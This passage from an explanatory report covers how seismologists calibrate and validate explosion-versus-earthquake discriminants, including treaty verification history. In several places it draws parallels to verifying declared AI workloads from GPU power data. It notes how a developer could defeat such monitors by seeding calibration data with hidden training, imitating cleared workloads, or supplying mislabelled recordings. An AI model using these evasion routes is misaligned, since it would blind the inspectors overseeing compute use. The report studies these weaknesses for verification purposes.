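Here y is the corrected log ratio, μEX the explosion average, σ the kriging uncertainty and 0.22 the scatter among explosions. If the kriging error and the scatter are normally distributed, the rule should wrongly screen out one explosion in 200. To be screened out, an event beside the twenty known earthquakes has to fall about 0.58 below the explosion average, while an event with no known events nearby has to fall 0.86 below. The same recording can therefore be enough to screen out an event in a well-studied region but not elsewhere, which is right for a monitor worried about missing a test.

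When Fisk and colleagues applied this kriged rule to 4,173 presumed earthquakes, it screened out about 73 per cent. With distance corrections alone, a threshold low enough to retain every known explosion would have screened out only about half. The kriged rule screened out none of 140 explosions, but Fisk and colleagues had set the significance level to produce that result, so it is weak evidence of the miss rate.

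Kriging can improve a discriminant even at a station that has recorded almost no explosions. For a station at Nilore in Pakistan, Walter and colleagues used 276 earthquakes and one explosion, India's test of 11 May 1998. Distance correction and kriging reduced the scatter of the log P/S ratio from 0.50 to 0.30. They estimated that the equal-error rate, the rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, fell from 19.8 to 8.6 per cent. The drop in scatter was measured, but with only one explosion recorded, the error rates depend on assuming that the Indian test was an average explosion and that other explosions would vary as much as earthquakes do.

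Bad labels are especially harmful here. If the twenty "earthquakes" in the table were really quarry blasts, the correction would subtract 0.38 from every later event at the quarry and remove most of the evidence that it was an explosion. Fisk and Bottone's team used only events above mb 3.5, partly to keep mine blasts out of their earthquake set. They also left each earthquake out of the calculation when testing it, because including it would shift the correction towards its own value and make it look more normal than it was.

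### When a station has enough calibration data

A new station starts with no local earthquakes to fit. Anderson, Fagan and colleagues, in *Discrimination Calibration Analysis Methods for Regional Stations*, propose a method they call empirical Bayes, which lets analysts use the station early and shows when it has enough data. They begin with the range of values that geophysics allows for each MDAC parameter and treat every value in that range as equally likely. Each recorded earthquake then changes the probabilities:

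probability of a value after the data ∝ probability before × likelihood of the data given that value

As the station records more earthquakes, the probability concentrates on a narrower range of values. The most probable value becomes the station's setting, and the width of the range measures its uncertainty. The station has enough data when this uncertainty is negligible compared with the other errors in the discriminant.

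Anderson and Fagan's group tried the method on 43 earthquakes recorded at Kanab, Utah. The attenuation and station terms were already precise, but the stress term was less precise because the group had used only high frequencies. They believed that no more than 100 well-chosen earthquakes would be needed, but had not yet verified this. The method tests only whether the corrections are precise, so it can be applied to a station that has never recorded an explosion.

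Precise corrections still leave errors behind. Anderson and colleagues divide a corrected amplitude into three parts:

corrected log amplitude = source-type average + event effect + station noise

The event effect covers everything about a particular source that the model leaves out, such as its depth or the direction in which the fault slipped. It shifts the amplitude at every station the same way, and its variance, τ², is called model inadequacy. Station noise, with variance σ², differs from station to station. If n stations record an event, the variance of their average is τ² + σ²/n.

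More stations therefore reduce the noise but not the event effect. From 41 earthquakes and 159 explosions at and around the Nevada Test Site, the group estimated τ² at 0.16 and σ² at 0.02 for Lg. One station gives a total variance of 0.18, four give 0.165, and a thousand would still give 0.16. Seismologists would need a better model of the source to reduce the variance much further.

The correlation between two stations' measurements of one event is τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is 0.89 for these Lg data. The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements that would be as informative as the correlated ones:

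effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For four stations this is 4/(1 + 3 × 0.89), or about 1.1. Four recordings of one explosion are worth hardly more than one.

Correlation between waves is more helpful. Most of what strengthens an event's Lg also strengthens its Pg, the P wave that travels through the crust, and the group found a correlation of 0.95 between the two. Dividing one by the other cancels most of the shared variation, which is a large part of the reason for using a ratio. By the group's figures, the standard deviation of a single station's log amplitude is about 0.52 for Pg and 0.42 for Lg, but that of the log ratio is only about 0.18.

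Averaging over stations can still prevent individual events from being misclassified. In the comparison by Walter and colleagues, one earthquake looked like an explosion at Kanab but not at Elko, and the average of the two stations separated earthquakes from explosions better than either station alone. *Regional Multistation Discriminants* (Anderson, Walter and colleagues, 2009) presents a later version of the error model that also uses data from stations that recorded only the P wave or only the S wave, which earlier methods discarded.

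### Looking for explosions without examples of them

Fisk, Gray and McCartor (1993), in *Applications of Generalized Likelihood Ratio Tests to Seismic Event Identification*, developed a formal test for outlier detection, which needs only earthquakes to calibrate it. The test statistic is a ratio of two likelihoods:

λ = (best likelihood if the new event belongs with the earthquakes) / (best likelihood if it does not)

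A small λ counts against the event being one of the earthquakes. When there is a single discriminant and the values follow a normal distribution, this works out as

λ = [1 + t²/(N − 1)]^(−(N+1)/2), where t = (x − m) / (s√(1 + 1/N))

N is the number of known earthquakes, m and s are their mean and standard deviation, and x is the new event's value. The square root accounts for the uncertainty from estimating m from only N events.

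The ten invented earthquakes from the first section have log10(P/S) values with a mean of 0.008 and a standard deviation of 0.164. A new event at 0.45 has a t of 2.57 and a λ of 0.049. The test flags it because λ is below 0.084, the critical value for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. This is equivalent to flagging any event with a log10(P/S) below −0.38 or above 0.40. The test would catch two of the five invented explosions (0.45 and 0.60). A threshold of 0.30, chosen using both the earthquakes and the explosions, caught three and raised no false alarms.

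The test does worse partly because it flags unusually low ratios as well as unusually high ones. It would flag an event at −0.45, whose S waves are unusually strong, although an explosion should produce weak ones. If analysts assume that explosions have high ratios here as they do elsewhere, they can ignore the low side. The upper limit then drops to 0.32, and the test catches three of the five.

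Real applications use several discriminants at once, and λ then rarely has a convenient formula for its critical value. Fisk and colleagues find the value by simulation, a technique called the parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit a distribution to the known earthquakes.
2. Draw an invented set of N earthquakes from it, plus one more to play the new event.
3. Calculate λ for that set.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and choose the value that only the desired share of the results, say 2.5 per cent, fall below.

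This fixes the false-alarm rate, though not the miss rate, as long as the fitted distribution is right and future earthquakes resemble past ones.

With only ten earthquakes from Vogtland, the test flagged all 13 quarry blasts there and none of the earthquakes. With 25 earthquakes from Steigen, it flagged 51 of 53 blasts on the Kola Peninsula. It also flagged three of 24 Steigen earthquakes, or 12.5 per cent, against a target of 2.5 per cent. The difference may be due to chance in a small sample, but it is a reason to check the actual rate rather than assume it matches the target.

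These results also somewhat overstate the test's performance. The team had up to 204 measurements for each event and chose the three for each region that best separated earthquakes from blasts. Although the team set the test's limits without using blasts, it had already used them to choose the measurements. In a region with no known explosions, researchers would have to choose the measurements another way.

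Adding the blasts to the calibration helped a little in the Kola and Steigen data, where a two-class version of the test correctly identified 52 of 53 blasts and 23 of 24 earthquakes. Using both classes made a much bigger difference in the reverse problem. When the team modelled the Kola blasts alone, none of the Steigen earthquakes counted as outliers. The outlier method depends on the known class being compact, and the blasts varied so much that almost anything fitted among them.

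*An evaluation of generalized likelihood Ratio Outlier Detection* reports good results at a station in western China, using 157 known earthquakes and 18 nuclear explosions. Seventeen of the explosions were at the test site in eastern Kazakhstan, so the evidence about Chinese explosions comes from a single event at China's Lop Nor site.

The main weakness of the method is that an unusual event need not be an explosion. Fisk, Gray and McCartor state explicitly that rejecting an event as an earthquake does not identify what else it might be. A mine collapse, a very shallow earthquake or two overlapping earthquakes might all be outliers, so the flag is a reason to investigate.

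AI workload classifiers have a similar problem, since a monitor can't collect examples of every form of secret training in advance. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted an outlier detector only to recordings of the work that an operator had declared, which was inference and idle time on one H200. Without any examples of training, the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows in each kind of disguised training tested. But it was also in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran harmless non-AI programs that hadn't been declared. An alarm therefore indicates undeclared work, and an inspector has to find out whether that work is training.

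The detector's threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from a set of declared recordings. If slightly more than 5 per cent of that set is really training, the threshold rises into the range of the training scores. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 of declared work, and detection of the best-hidden training run fell to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so its ordinary output would not have revealed the problem. A seismologist faces the same risk if an earthquake catalogue contains a few unrecognised explosions.

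### How many known events an error rate needs

Suppose a rule has classified n known explosions and missed none. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Independent trials with no errors | Rough bound, 3/n | Exact bound |
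|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 13 | 23% | 21% |
| 17 | 18% | 16% |
| 59 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A discriminant that correctly identified all six North Korean tests could still have a miss rate of 39 per cent. The method that correctly identified all 13 Vogtland blasts could still miss a fifth of such blasts. To show that a miss rate is below 1 per cent, a monitor must correctly identify 299 explosions without an error, far more than any country except the United States and the Soviet Union has carried out.

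A similar rule applies to false alarms per hour. Kimpson's detector raised none in 0.475 hours of declared text generation, so the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by 0.475, or about six an hour. Nearly all of the study's other declared recordings on the test day were of an idle chip, so they can't lower that bound.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and were not used to set the rule. The 140 explosions that Fisk and Bottone's rule retained would give a bound of about 2 per cent, but the choice of significance level guaranteed that the rule would miss none of them. Their independence is also doubtful, because 99 of the 160 explosions in the collection came from Nevada.

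Repeated recordings of one source are not independent, because they share the same event effect. Ten correct classifications of recordings from one explosion are therefore closer to one success than to ten. Different explosions at a single test site are less alike than recordings of the same explosion, but they still provide only one example of a site.

Workload datasets can contain many more recordings than distinct workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. For estimating how well a classifier will do on a new language model, the relevant sample size is closer to 17 than to 930. Even if the classifier got all 17 right, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its error rate would be 16 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari cut 1,396 runs into 26,496 windows, an average of 19 per run. If the correlation between errors in the same run were 0.5,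 the effective sample size would be 26,496/(1 + 18 × 0.5), or about 2,650. Some runs also repeated the same workload, which could reduce it further. They kept all the windows from a run together when testing, which prevents the classifier from being tested on a run it has already seen but doesn't increase the number of independent runs.

Combining discriminants also requires more data. With five discriminants, there are five variances and ten correlations to estimate for each type of event. When examples are few or some measurements are missing, the estimates can be inconsistent, implying a negative variance for some combination of discriminants. Anderson and Fagan's group developed a way to adjust the estimates just enough to remove the inconsistency, which makes the calculation work but adds no information about the events.

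### Base rates

An inspector needs to know the base rate, the share of all events that are of the kind being looked for, as well as the classifier's error rates to work out how likely a flagged event is to be correctly identified. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 processors in a data centre are training a model, and the classifier has the 98.9 per cent detection rate and 3.06 per cent false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured on undisguised workloads. It would correctly flag about 989 processors and wrongly flag about 3,029, so only about a quarter of the flagged processors would be training a model.

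| | Processors | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | 989 | 11 |
| Not training | 99,000 | 3,029 | 95,971 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,018 | 95,982 |

Only 989 of the 4,018 flags are correct, or about 25 per cent. If just 100 processors were training, the share would be about 3 per cent. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add only 11 correct flags, so in this setting the false-alarm rate matters far more. It would have to fall to about 1 per cent for half the flags to be correct.

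A classifier that mistakes a workload for training once will probably do so again, because the workload still has whatever feature caused the error. Requiring two flags from separate recordings would therefore probably remove fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, it would cut the false alarms from 3,029 to about 93 and still catch 978 of the 1,000. Kimpson ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings of prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. One flagged 2.4 per cent of the windows. The other, which Gargiulo and Kulp had also fitted on disguised training, flagged every window, and recording the same work again would not have changed that.

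An average false-alarm rate of 3 per cent might therefore mean that every harmless workload has a small chance of being flagged, or that one in 33 is always flagged. In the second case, a data centre that never runs the problem workload would have no false alarms, while a centre that used half its processors to run it would have 50,000. Inspectors could clear all 50,000 together once they had identified the workload, but an operator who learned which workload they had cleared would know what to imitate.

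## Explosions set off or disclosed to supply calibration data

People who set off an explosion know its type, place, time and size before any seismometer records it. Few catalogue entries have ground truth this good, and governments have spent heavily to get it. A government can place a charge wherever seismologists need an example within its own borders. To get data on rock in another country, seismologists depend on that country's government, which has its own reasons for helping and may not supply honest figures.

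### The Non-Proliferation Experiment

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. On 22 September 1993, the US Department of Energy detonated 1.29 million kg of blasting agent in volcanic rock 389 m beneath Rainier Mesa, at the Nevada Test Site. *Comparison of chemical and nuclear explosions* gives the energy as about 1.1 kilotons, equivalent to about 1,100 tons of TNT. Earlier nuclear tests had taken place in the same tunnel complex.

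The department worried that a country could pass off a nuclear test as a mining or construction blast. It wanted to measure how chemical and nuclear explosions differ in the same geology so that monitors could tell them apart, according to IRIS's archive entry for the data, *Non Proliferation Experiment Product Chemical Kiloton Experiment*.

*Regional seismic observations of the Non-Proliferation Experiment at the Livermore NTS Network* compares the chemical explosion with nuclear tests of similar magnitude in the same tunnels, using four stations, and finds very little difference. The seismograms were very similar between 0.5 and 5 Hz. The chemical explosion had relatively less energy below that range and more above it, but the nuclear tests varied so much among themselves that the type of explosive may not have been the cause. The chemical explosion's P/S ratios also looked like those of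 nuclear tests.

The chemical explosion produced larger waves than its energy would suggest. Formulas fitted to nuclear tests gave it a yield (the energy released) of 2.2 or 2.3 kilotons, depending on the type of wave. *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory seismic yield determination for the NPE* gives a separate estimate of 1.9 kilotons, with a standard deviation of 19 per cent. As a rule of thumb, a chemical charge produces seismic waves like those of a nuclear explosion with about twice its energy. Analysts can allow for this when they choose the size of a charge.

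The Livermore team concluded that seismic waves alone may not be enough to show that a contained chemical explosion is not nuclear, which undercut the department's original purpose. For the same reason, the team concluded that such explosions might substitute for nuclear tests when seismologists calibrate discriminants in regions without a past nuclear test. Both conclusions apply only to contained underground charges that go off all at once, not to ordinary ripple-fired mine blasts. They also rest mainly on one explosion, at a site where seismologists already had many nuclear tests for comparison.

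Carr, in *The Non-Proliferation Experiment recorded at the Pinedale Seismic Research Facility*, tested whether the similarity held at a greater distance. Pinedale is in Wyoming, about 840 km from the explosion, and one of its stations had already recorded 14 nuclear tests and four earthquakes on or near the test site. Four of the five discriminants Carr tried separated the nuclear tests from the earthquakes, and on all four the chemical explosion fell among the nuclear tests. The fifth, which compared the Lg and Pg waves, didn't separate the groups clearly.

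Carr then added 29 earthquakes from elsewhere in the western United States, and every discriminant except Ms:mb failed. Even Ms:mb put two small Wyoming earthquakes on the explosion side. The nuclear tests, for example, had higher corner frequencies than the four local earthquakes, but so did the earthquakes from farther away. All four local earthquakes had happened on 28 and 29 June 1992, and their corner frequencies seem to have been unusually low. Carr attributed the wider failure to the different paths the waves had taken. A fully reliable label for the explosion could not make up for having only four local earthquakes.

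### The Source Physics Experiment

The 1993 charge weighed more than a thousand tonnes, and anyone is unlikely to repeat such an explosion in many regions. Later American experiments used much smaller charges, mostly to learn why explosions produce the waves they do. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, began the Source Physics Experiment in Nevada in 2011. One of the experiment's main questions was how explosions make S waves. Pyle and Walter found no broad agreement on the answer.

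Between 2011 and 2016, the experimenters fired six charges of about 100 kg to 5 tonnes in granite. They reused one hole so that the path to each sensor stayed nearly the same as they changed the size and depth of the charge. In 2018 and 2019, they fired four more in another hole in dry alluvium, a loose sediment, which let them compare the effects of hard and soft rock.

The last of the four, DAG-4, took place on 22 June 2019. EarthScope's *Nuclear explosion monitoring gets a new dataset* describes it as a 10-ton charge at a depth of 51 m, which instruments recorded from 10 m away to more than 250 km. Although 51 m sounds shallow, it was deep for such a small charge. Engineers compare burial depths by dividing by the cube root of the yield in kilotons:

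51 / 0.01^(1/3) = 51 / 0.215 ≈ 237 m

American nuclear tests were usually buried at a scaled depth of about 120 m or more. DAG-4 therefore resembled a rather deeply buried test, and Taylor had found that unusually deep tests can look like earthquakes on some discriminants. Seismologists also commonly assume that an explosion's corner frequency varies with the inverse cube root of its yield. If so, DAG-4's would be nearly five times that of a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the same rock. A threshold taken from small charges at one frequency shouldn't be applied to a kiloton explosion at the same frequency without a correction.

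Rebecca Rodd of Livermore and colleagues used DAG-4 to build a public benchmark, a dataset on which research groups can test their detection programs. It covers two weeks of recordings from 29 seismic and infrasound sensors (infrasound is sound too low for people to hear), along with data from two magnetometer stations. Rodd and colleagues left out the sensors nearest the explosion because a real monitor would not have them. An expert analyst went through the recordings by hand and found 485 events.

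| Type of event | Number | Main basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 295 | Listed in the US earthquake catalogue |
| Probable earthquake | 104 | Not in the catalogue and did not meet the explosion criteria |
| Explosion | 25 | Explosion-like signal, daytime, at a known explosion site |
| Infrasound only | 54 | Probably activity at an army ammunition plant |
| Infrasound and seismic, source unknown | 7 | None |

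The analyst did not use discrimination software, which keeps the labels partly independent of the programs that people will test on them. But one criterion for labelling an event an explosion was that its signal had several characteristics of one, so the dataset would overstate the accuracy of a program that relies on the same characteristics. DAG-4 is the only explosion in the set whose label comes from the people who fired it. A program that correctly identifies DAG-4 could still have a miss rate of 95 per cent, by the formula for a record without errors. The benchmark is much better for measuring a program's false alarms on two weeks of ordinary events in Nevada.

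Carr ran into the problem that earthquakes and explosions come from different places. These charges don't solve it, but the project's third phase, the Rock Valley Direct Comparison, is meant to. Its designers chose a site in southern Nevada where a series of unusually shallow earthquakes occurred in 1993, and planned to set off a chemical explosion at the same place and depth. Waves from both sources would take nearly the same path to a given station, so any remaining difference should come from the sources. That would be a very clean test of whether the P/S ratio measures the type of source, but it would not provide corrections for paths anywhere else.

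### A rehearsal for detecting muffled tests

A government that wants to hide a nuclear test can detonate the device in a large underground chamber. The air in the chamber absorbs much of the shock, so the rock moves less. Seismologists call this decoupling. An ordinary test, with the device packed closely into rock, is called coupled.

The best-known example is Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton nuclear explosion set off to be measured. The United States fired it in December 1966 in a Mississippi salt dome, inside a cavity left by a larger test two years earlier. At low frequencies, its waves were about 70 times smaller than expected from a coupled explosion of the same yield. A 70-fold reduction in amplitude lowers magnitude by log10(70), or about 1.8, so a test that would have had an mb of 4.0 would have one of about 2.2. Mine blasts and small earthquakes are far more common at the lower magnitude.

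Known decoupled explosions are very rare, partly because a country that has hidden a test has no reason to confirm it. On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off a chemical explosion in P Tunnel, in Area 12 of the Nevada site, in an experiment it described as "especially focused" on decoupled explosions (NNSA 2026). The equipment it listed included seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, weather instruments, and samplers for gases and radioactive tracers. NNSA planned to use the data to check scientific models and refine detection algorithms.

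NNSA gave neither the size of the charge nor the dimensions of any chamber, and it did not state outright that the charge was decoupled. If it was, as the stated purpose suggests, NNSA now has a labelled example of an evasive event, which ordinary catalogues almost never contain. An earlier chemical explosion in the same tunnel, on 18 October 2023, may provide a good comparison. NNSA (2023) said that explosion was meant to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests, and Popular Science's *How an underground explosion in Nevada will help the US* reports that it used the same kinds of sensors. If the 2023 charge was coupled, comparing the two explosions would show how much the chamber reduced the waves at each frequency and whether it changed the P/S ratio.

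Such a comparison would still leave many questions unanswered, because a chemical explosion fills a chamber with hot gas from the explosive, while a nuclear one heats the air and walls differently. The result would also apply most directly to a single chamber in the volcanic rock of a Nevada mesa.

Radioactive tracers released in an experiment can help researchers learn how radioactive gases travel through broken rock. Monitors also look for such gases escaping from underground because a chemical explosion can look the same as a nuclear one on a seismogram.

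NNSA had a political reason to publicise the experiment as well as a technical reason to conduct it. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reports that NNSA's announcement referred to the US accusation that China carried out a decoupled test in June 2020, which China has called "entirely unfounded". Outsiders could check NNSA's account more easily if the agency published the recordings, as the researchers did for DAG-4, but NNSA did not promise to do so in its September announcement.

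### Why Soviet tests looked too large

During the Cold War, the main argument over calibration was about the size of explosions whose type nobody disputed. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. American officials had to estimate Soviet yields from distant seismograms, and some tests appeared to exceed the limit. In an article listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, Michael Krepon recalls that arguments over Soviet cheating delayed the treaty in the Senate during the Reagan administration.

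To turn a magnitude into a yield, seismologists fit a line to explosions whose yields they know. The United States had plenty of these in Nevada but almost none at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site. The American seismologist John Murphy's widely used formulas show how much the two places differ, with Y as the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log10 Y

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10 Y

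The hot mantle beneath Nevada absorbs more of the P wave's energy than the colder mantle beneath Semipalatinsk, so the same explosion has a higher mb at Semipalatinsk. Using the Nevada formula on a Soviet test would therefore overestimate its yield.

| True yield at Semipalatinsk | mb | Yield from the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kt | 5.72 | 169 kt |
| 100 kt | 5.95 | 321 kt |
| 150 kt | 6.08 | 467 kt |

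Without a correction, even a Soviet test at a third of the legal limit would look like a violation. By the late 1970s American officials knew about the problem and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada line. The dispute was over how much to subtract. At the limit of 150 kilotons, the two formulas differ by 0.40 magnitude units, so an analyst who subtracted only 0.20 would still estimate a 150-kiloton test at about 264 kilotons.

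Several kinds of evidence pointed to a large correction. In 1984 Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes estimated Soviet yields from surface waves, which the hot mantle affects much less, and concluded that the tests were consistent with the limit. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site, which let scientists study how well the local rock transmitted waves. The same year, the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 per cent. None of this was as convincing as an on-site measurement of a Soviet explosion's yield.

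The Nevada formula worked in Nevada but did not transfer to the Soviet events. Source identification was not the problem, since everyone agreed that the events were nuclear explosions. A known yield helps fix the height of the magnitude-yield line at a test site, but it does little to set the P/S threshold between explosions and earthquakes, because that also requires data from local earthquakes.

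### Yields from the treaty and the Joint Verification Experiment

The 1974 treaty had a protocol meant to prevent such a dispute. Each country would give the other the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area. The yields had to be at least a tenth of the 150-kiloton limit, since very small tests would have been a poor guide to large ones. The countries would also exchange information on the geology of their sites.

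But the data exchange was due only when the treaty was ratified. The Senate was reluctant to ratify it because it doubted the United States could verify compliance, and without ratification the United States did not receive the data that would have made verification easier.

The two governments got around this in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August, Soviet scientists measured Kearsarge, the American test in Nevada that the National Research Council compared with the Yucca Mountain earthquake. On 14 September, American scientists measured Shagan, a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk. Both tests had planned yields of between 100 and 150 kilotons.

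The visitors estimated the yield themselves, using a cable they ran down a hole close to the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and instruments at the surface recorded the remaining length from moment to moment. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the rate of crushing gives an estimate of the yield. Because this method does not use seismic waves, it supplied independent ground truth for size, which scientists could compare with the magnitude from distant stations. For Shagan, the cable estimate agreed well with seismic estimates that allowed for the difference in rock.

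Each country also disclosed data on five earlier tests, which were much harder to check. If a government understated all its past yields by a quarter, anyone who fitted a line to those figures would understate every later yield by a quarter too, and a 200-kiloton test would appear to be at the limit. An AI developer that supplied mislabelled recordings could bias a workload classifier in a similar way.

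A yield measured by visitors gives some protection against false declarations, because the measured test and the declared ones should lie on the same line relating magnitude to yield. With the Semipalatinsk formula, understating yields by a quarter shifts the line by 0.75 × log10(1/0.75), or about 0.09 magnitude units. Ordinary differences between explosions could hide a shift that small, so a single measured test could expose a large understatement but probably not one of this size.

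Both governments had reasons to cooperate. The Soviet Union wanted to show that it had kept to the limit, and wanted progress towards a complete ban on testing. The Reagan administration wanted to demonstrate the cable method, which it preferred to relying on seismology alone. Each also opened its site in return for access to the other's. Because this arrangement relied on the host acknowledging the test, it would have been no use for an explosion that the host denied carrying out.

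A new protocol signed in 1990 allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons and the use of seismic stations inside the testing country. It came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test. Two of the stations that recorded the 1993 chemical explosion at Pinedale were of a type that, according to Carr, the United States had developed for this treaty.

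### Notices of large chemical explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but has not yet entered into force, includes voluntary measures for collecting calibration data. Each country should report any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more, in advance if possible. The notice should give the explosion's location, time and purpose, the type and amount of explosive, and the arrangement of the charge. Governments can also report other large blasts once a year.

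A government that sends such a notice makes other countries less likely to suspect the blast. The notice also gives seismologists a precise time and place, and a label that doesn't come from seismic data. But the 300-tonne threshold is high. The 1993 explosion, at about 1,100 tons of TNT equivalent, was between three and four times the threshold, while DAG-4 was about a thirtieth of it. Most small explosions, for which monitors most need labels, fall outside the scheme. Many large mine blasts do too, because they are ripple-fired.

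The Department of Energy worried in 1993 that a false notice could also be used to hide a nuclear test. Seismic waves may not distinguish such a test from the reported blast, so someone might have to visit the site or look for radioactive gas. The treaty lets governments invite outsiders to the sites of reported blasts but does not require it.

Governments can also arrange explosions to calibrate the treaty's monitoring network. Between 1998 and 2000, Kazakhstan and the United States fired three charges of about 100 tonnes each in old nuclear test tunnels at Semipalatinsk. The project helped Kazakhstan close the tunnels and gave seismologists explosions with exactly known times and locations. Scientists from both countries took part, so neither had to rely on the other's account. The explosions were especially useful for correcting the travel times of seismic waves, which makes estimates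 of where events occurred more accurate. They were also confirmed explosions in a region where seismologists already had many examples of nuclear tests.

### The espionage charge against Youlin Chen

Much of the exchange of seismic data depends on scientists who work across borders, and a case in China has raised concerns about their safety. Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist from Boston, has published research on distinguishing North Korea's nuclear tests from earthquakes. According to AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026), Chinese state security officers arrested Chen at a Beijing airport on 5 November 2024, after a trip that included family visits and lectures at two universities.

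China has charged Chen with espionage, according to Global Reach, an American nonprofit advising the family, which is quoted in ABC News' *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China* (2026). *Boston seismologist's family breaks silence after 2 years of secret detention* (Samson, 2026) dates the charge to 1 May 2025. Chen's family denies the charge. In March 2026, the US government designated Chen as wrongfully detained. China's foreign ministry rejected that description in July but did not deny holding Chen, according to CBS News' *China rejects report that U.S. scientist Youlin Chen is being wrongfully detained* (2026). Chen was still in detention on 22 September, when *Wife of detained Chinese American scientist hopes Trump brings up his case* (Tang, 2026) reported an interview with Chen's wife, Yufang Rong.

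The charge has not been shown to concern seismic data. Rong told Reuters that officials had interrogated Chen more than 100 times about the research on North Korean tests. Eric Lebson of Global Reach said that the State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory had funded this research, that Chinese academics had collaborated on it, and that it used publicly available Chinese data. Lebson, who advises the family, believes China wants Chen's expertise to help it conceal nuclear tests by decoupling, but offered no direct evidence of that motive.

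Human-rights groups argue that Chinese law lets the authorities classify public data as secret after the fact. If they did this to seismic recordings, a scientist could be at risk for having used data that was public at the time. Even without a trial or a public explanation of the charge, the case may make seismologists more reluctant to travel to China or work with colleagues there.

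## Calibrated discriminants in new regions and disputed cases

Seismologists who can't get labelled events from a region have to use a discriminant calibrated somewhere else. Researchers can measure how well this works by testing the discriminant on held-out regions. Real disputes are a harder test because they involve small events, few stations and governments with a stake in the answer, and some are never settled.

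### Training on three regions and testing on a fourth

In 2022, Kong and colleagues trained a neural network on four collections of recordings from the western United States, and it lost accuracy in new regions. All the explosions were single chemical charges that researchers fired for their own studies, so the explosion labels are about as reliable as possible.

| Region | Shots | Earthquakes | Explosion recordings | Earthquake recordings |
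|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada (Source Physics Experiment) | 5 | 110 | 149 | 2,216 |
| Bighorn Mountains, Wyoming | 21 | 19 | 4,394 | 3,297 |
| Mount St Helens, Washington | 23 | 91 | 1,652 | 26,751 |
| Salton Sea, California | 41 | 70 | 2,307 | 4,047 |

To get similar numbers of explosion and earthquake examples, the team cut 21 slightly different 50-second windows from every explosion recording and five from every earthquake recording. That produced 178,059 explosion examples from 90 shots, or almost 2,000 per shot. The relevant sample size for judging how well the network would handle a new explosion is therefore closer to 90, and for a new region it is only four. A random split of the recordings can put recordings of the same shot in both the training and test data, which probably helped the network reach its near-perfect score of 0.99.

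To address this, the team built a network with two branches. One learns patterns from the raw waveform, and the other takes the measured P/S ratio at 10–18 Hz. Adding the ratio made almost no difference on the random split. When the team trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, the combined network did best in all four cases, but it still did much worse than on the random split.

Kong, Walter and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination*, went back to the same data with a different idea. A network that takes the P/S ratio as an input needs a good measurement of it for every new event. They tried teaching the network about the ratio during training instead, by penalising it for disagreeing with a simple rule:

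total penalty = λ1 × (disagreement with the true label) + λ2 × (disagreement with the P/S rule)

The rule classified a recording as an explosion if its P/S ratio was above 1, and the weights λ1 and λ2 set how much each kind of disagreement counted. Using the rule helped the network only at Mount St Helens. It made little difference in Wyoming and at the Salton Sea and made the network worse in Nevada, although the team had expected it to help in new regions.

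The penalty often pushed the network towards a mistake because the rule was wrong for 24 per cent of the data. About 10 per cent of the earthquake recordings had a ratio above 1, and about 35 per cent of the explosion recordings had a ratio below 1. When the team removed all the recordings that broke the rule, the penalty improved the results in every region, though only slightly at the Salton Sea. A monitor couldn't remove such recordings for new events without already knowing the events' true type.

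The two-branch network beat the penalised one throughout. The ratio was too unreliable to serve as a rule, but it was still useful as one piece of evidence among others. On its own, it did better than the waveform network in two of the held-out regions, Wyoming and Mount St Helens.

The 35 per cent miss rate is for one station at a time. An earthquake sends out weak S waves in some directions, and the rock near a station can distort either wave, so averaging over several stations should reduce both kinds of error. But small events far from any network often leave a usable signal at only one station.

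These tests also changed little apart from the region. All four regions are in the western United States, every shot had a local magnitude between 0.6 and 2.3, and every station was within 250 km. A deeper explosion, a different firing method or a station 700 km away might cause a larger drop.

### American shots and Swedish mine blasts

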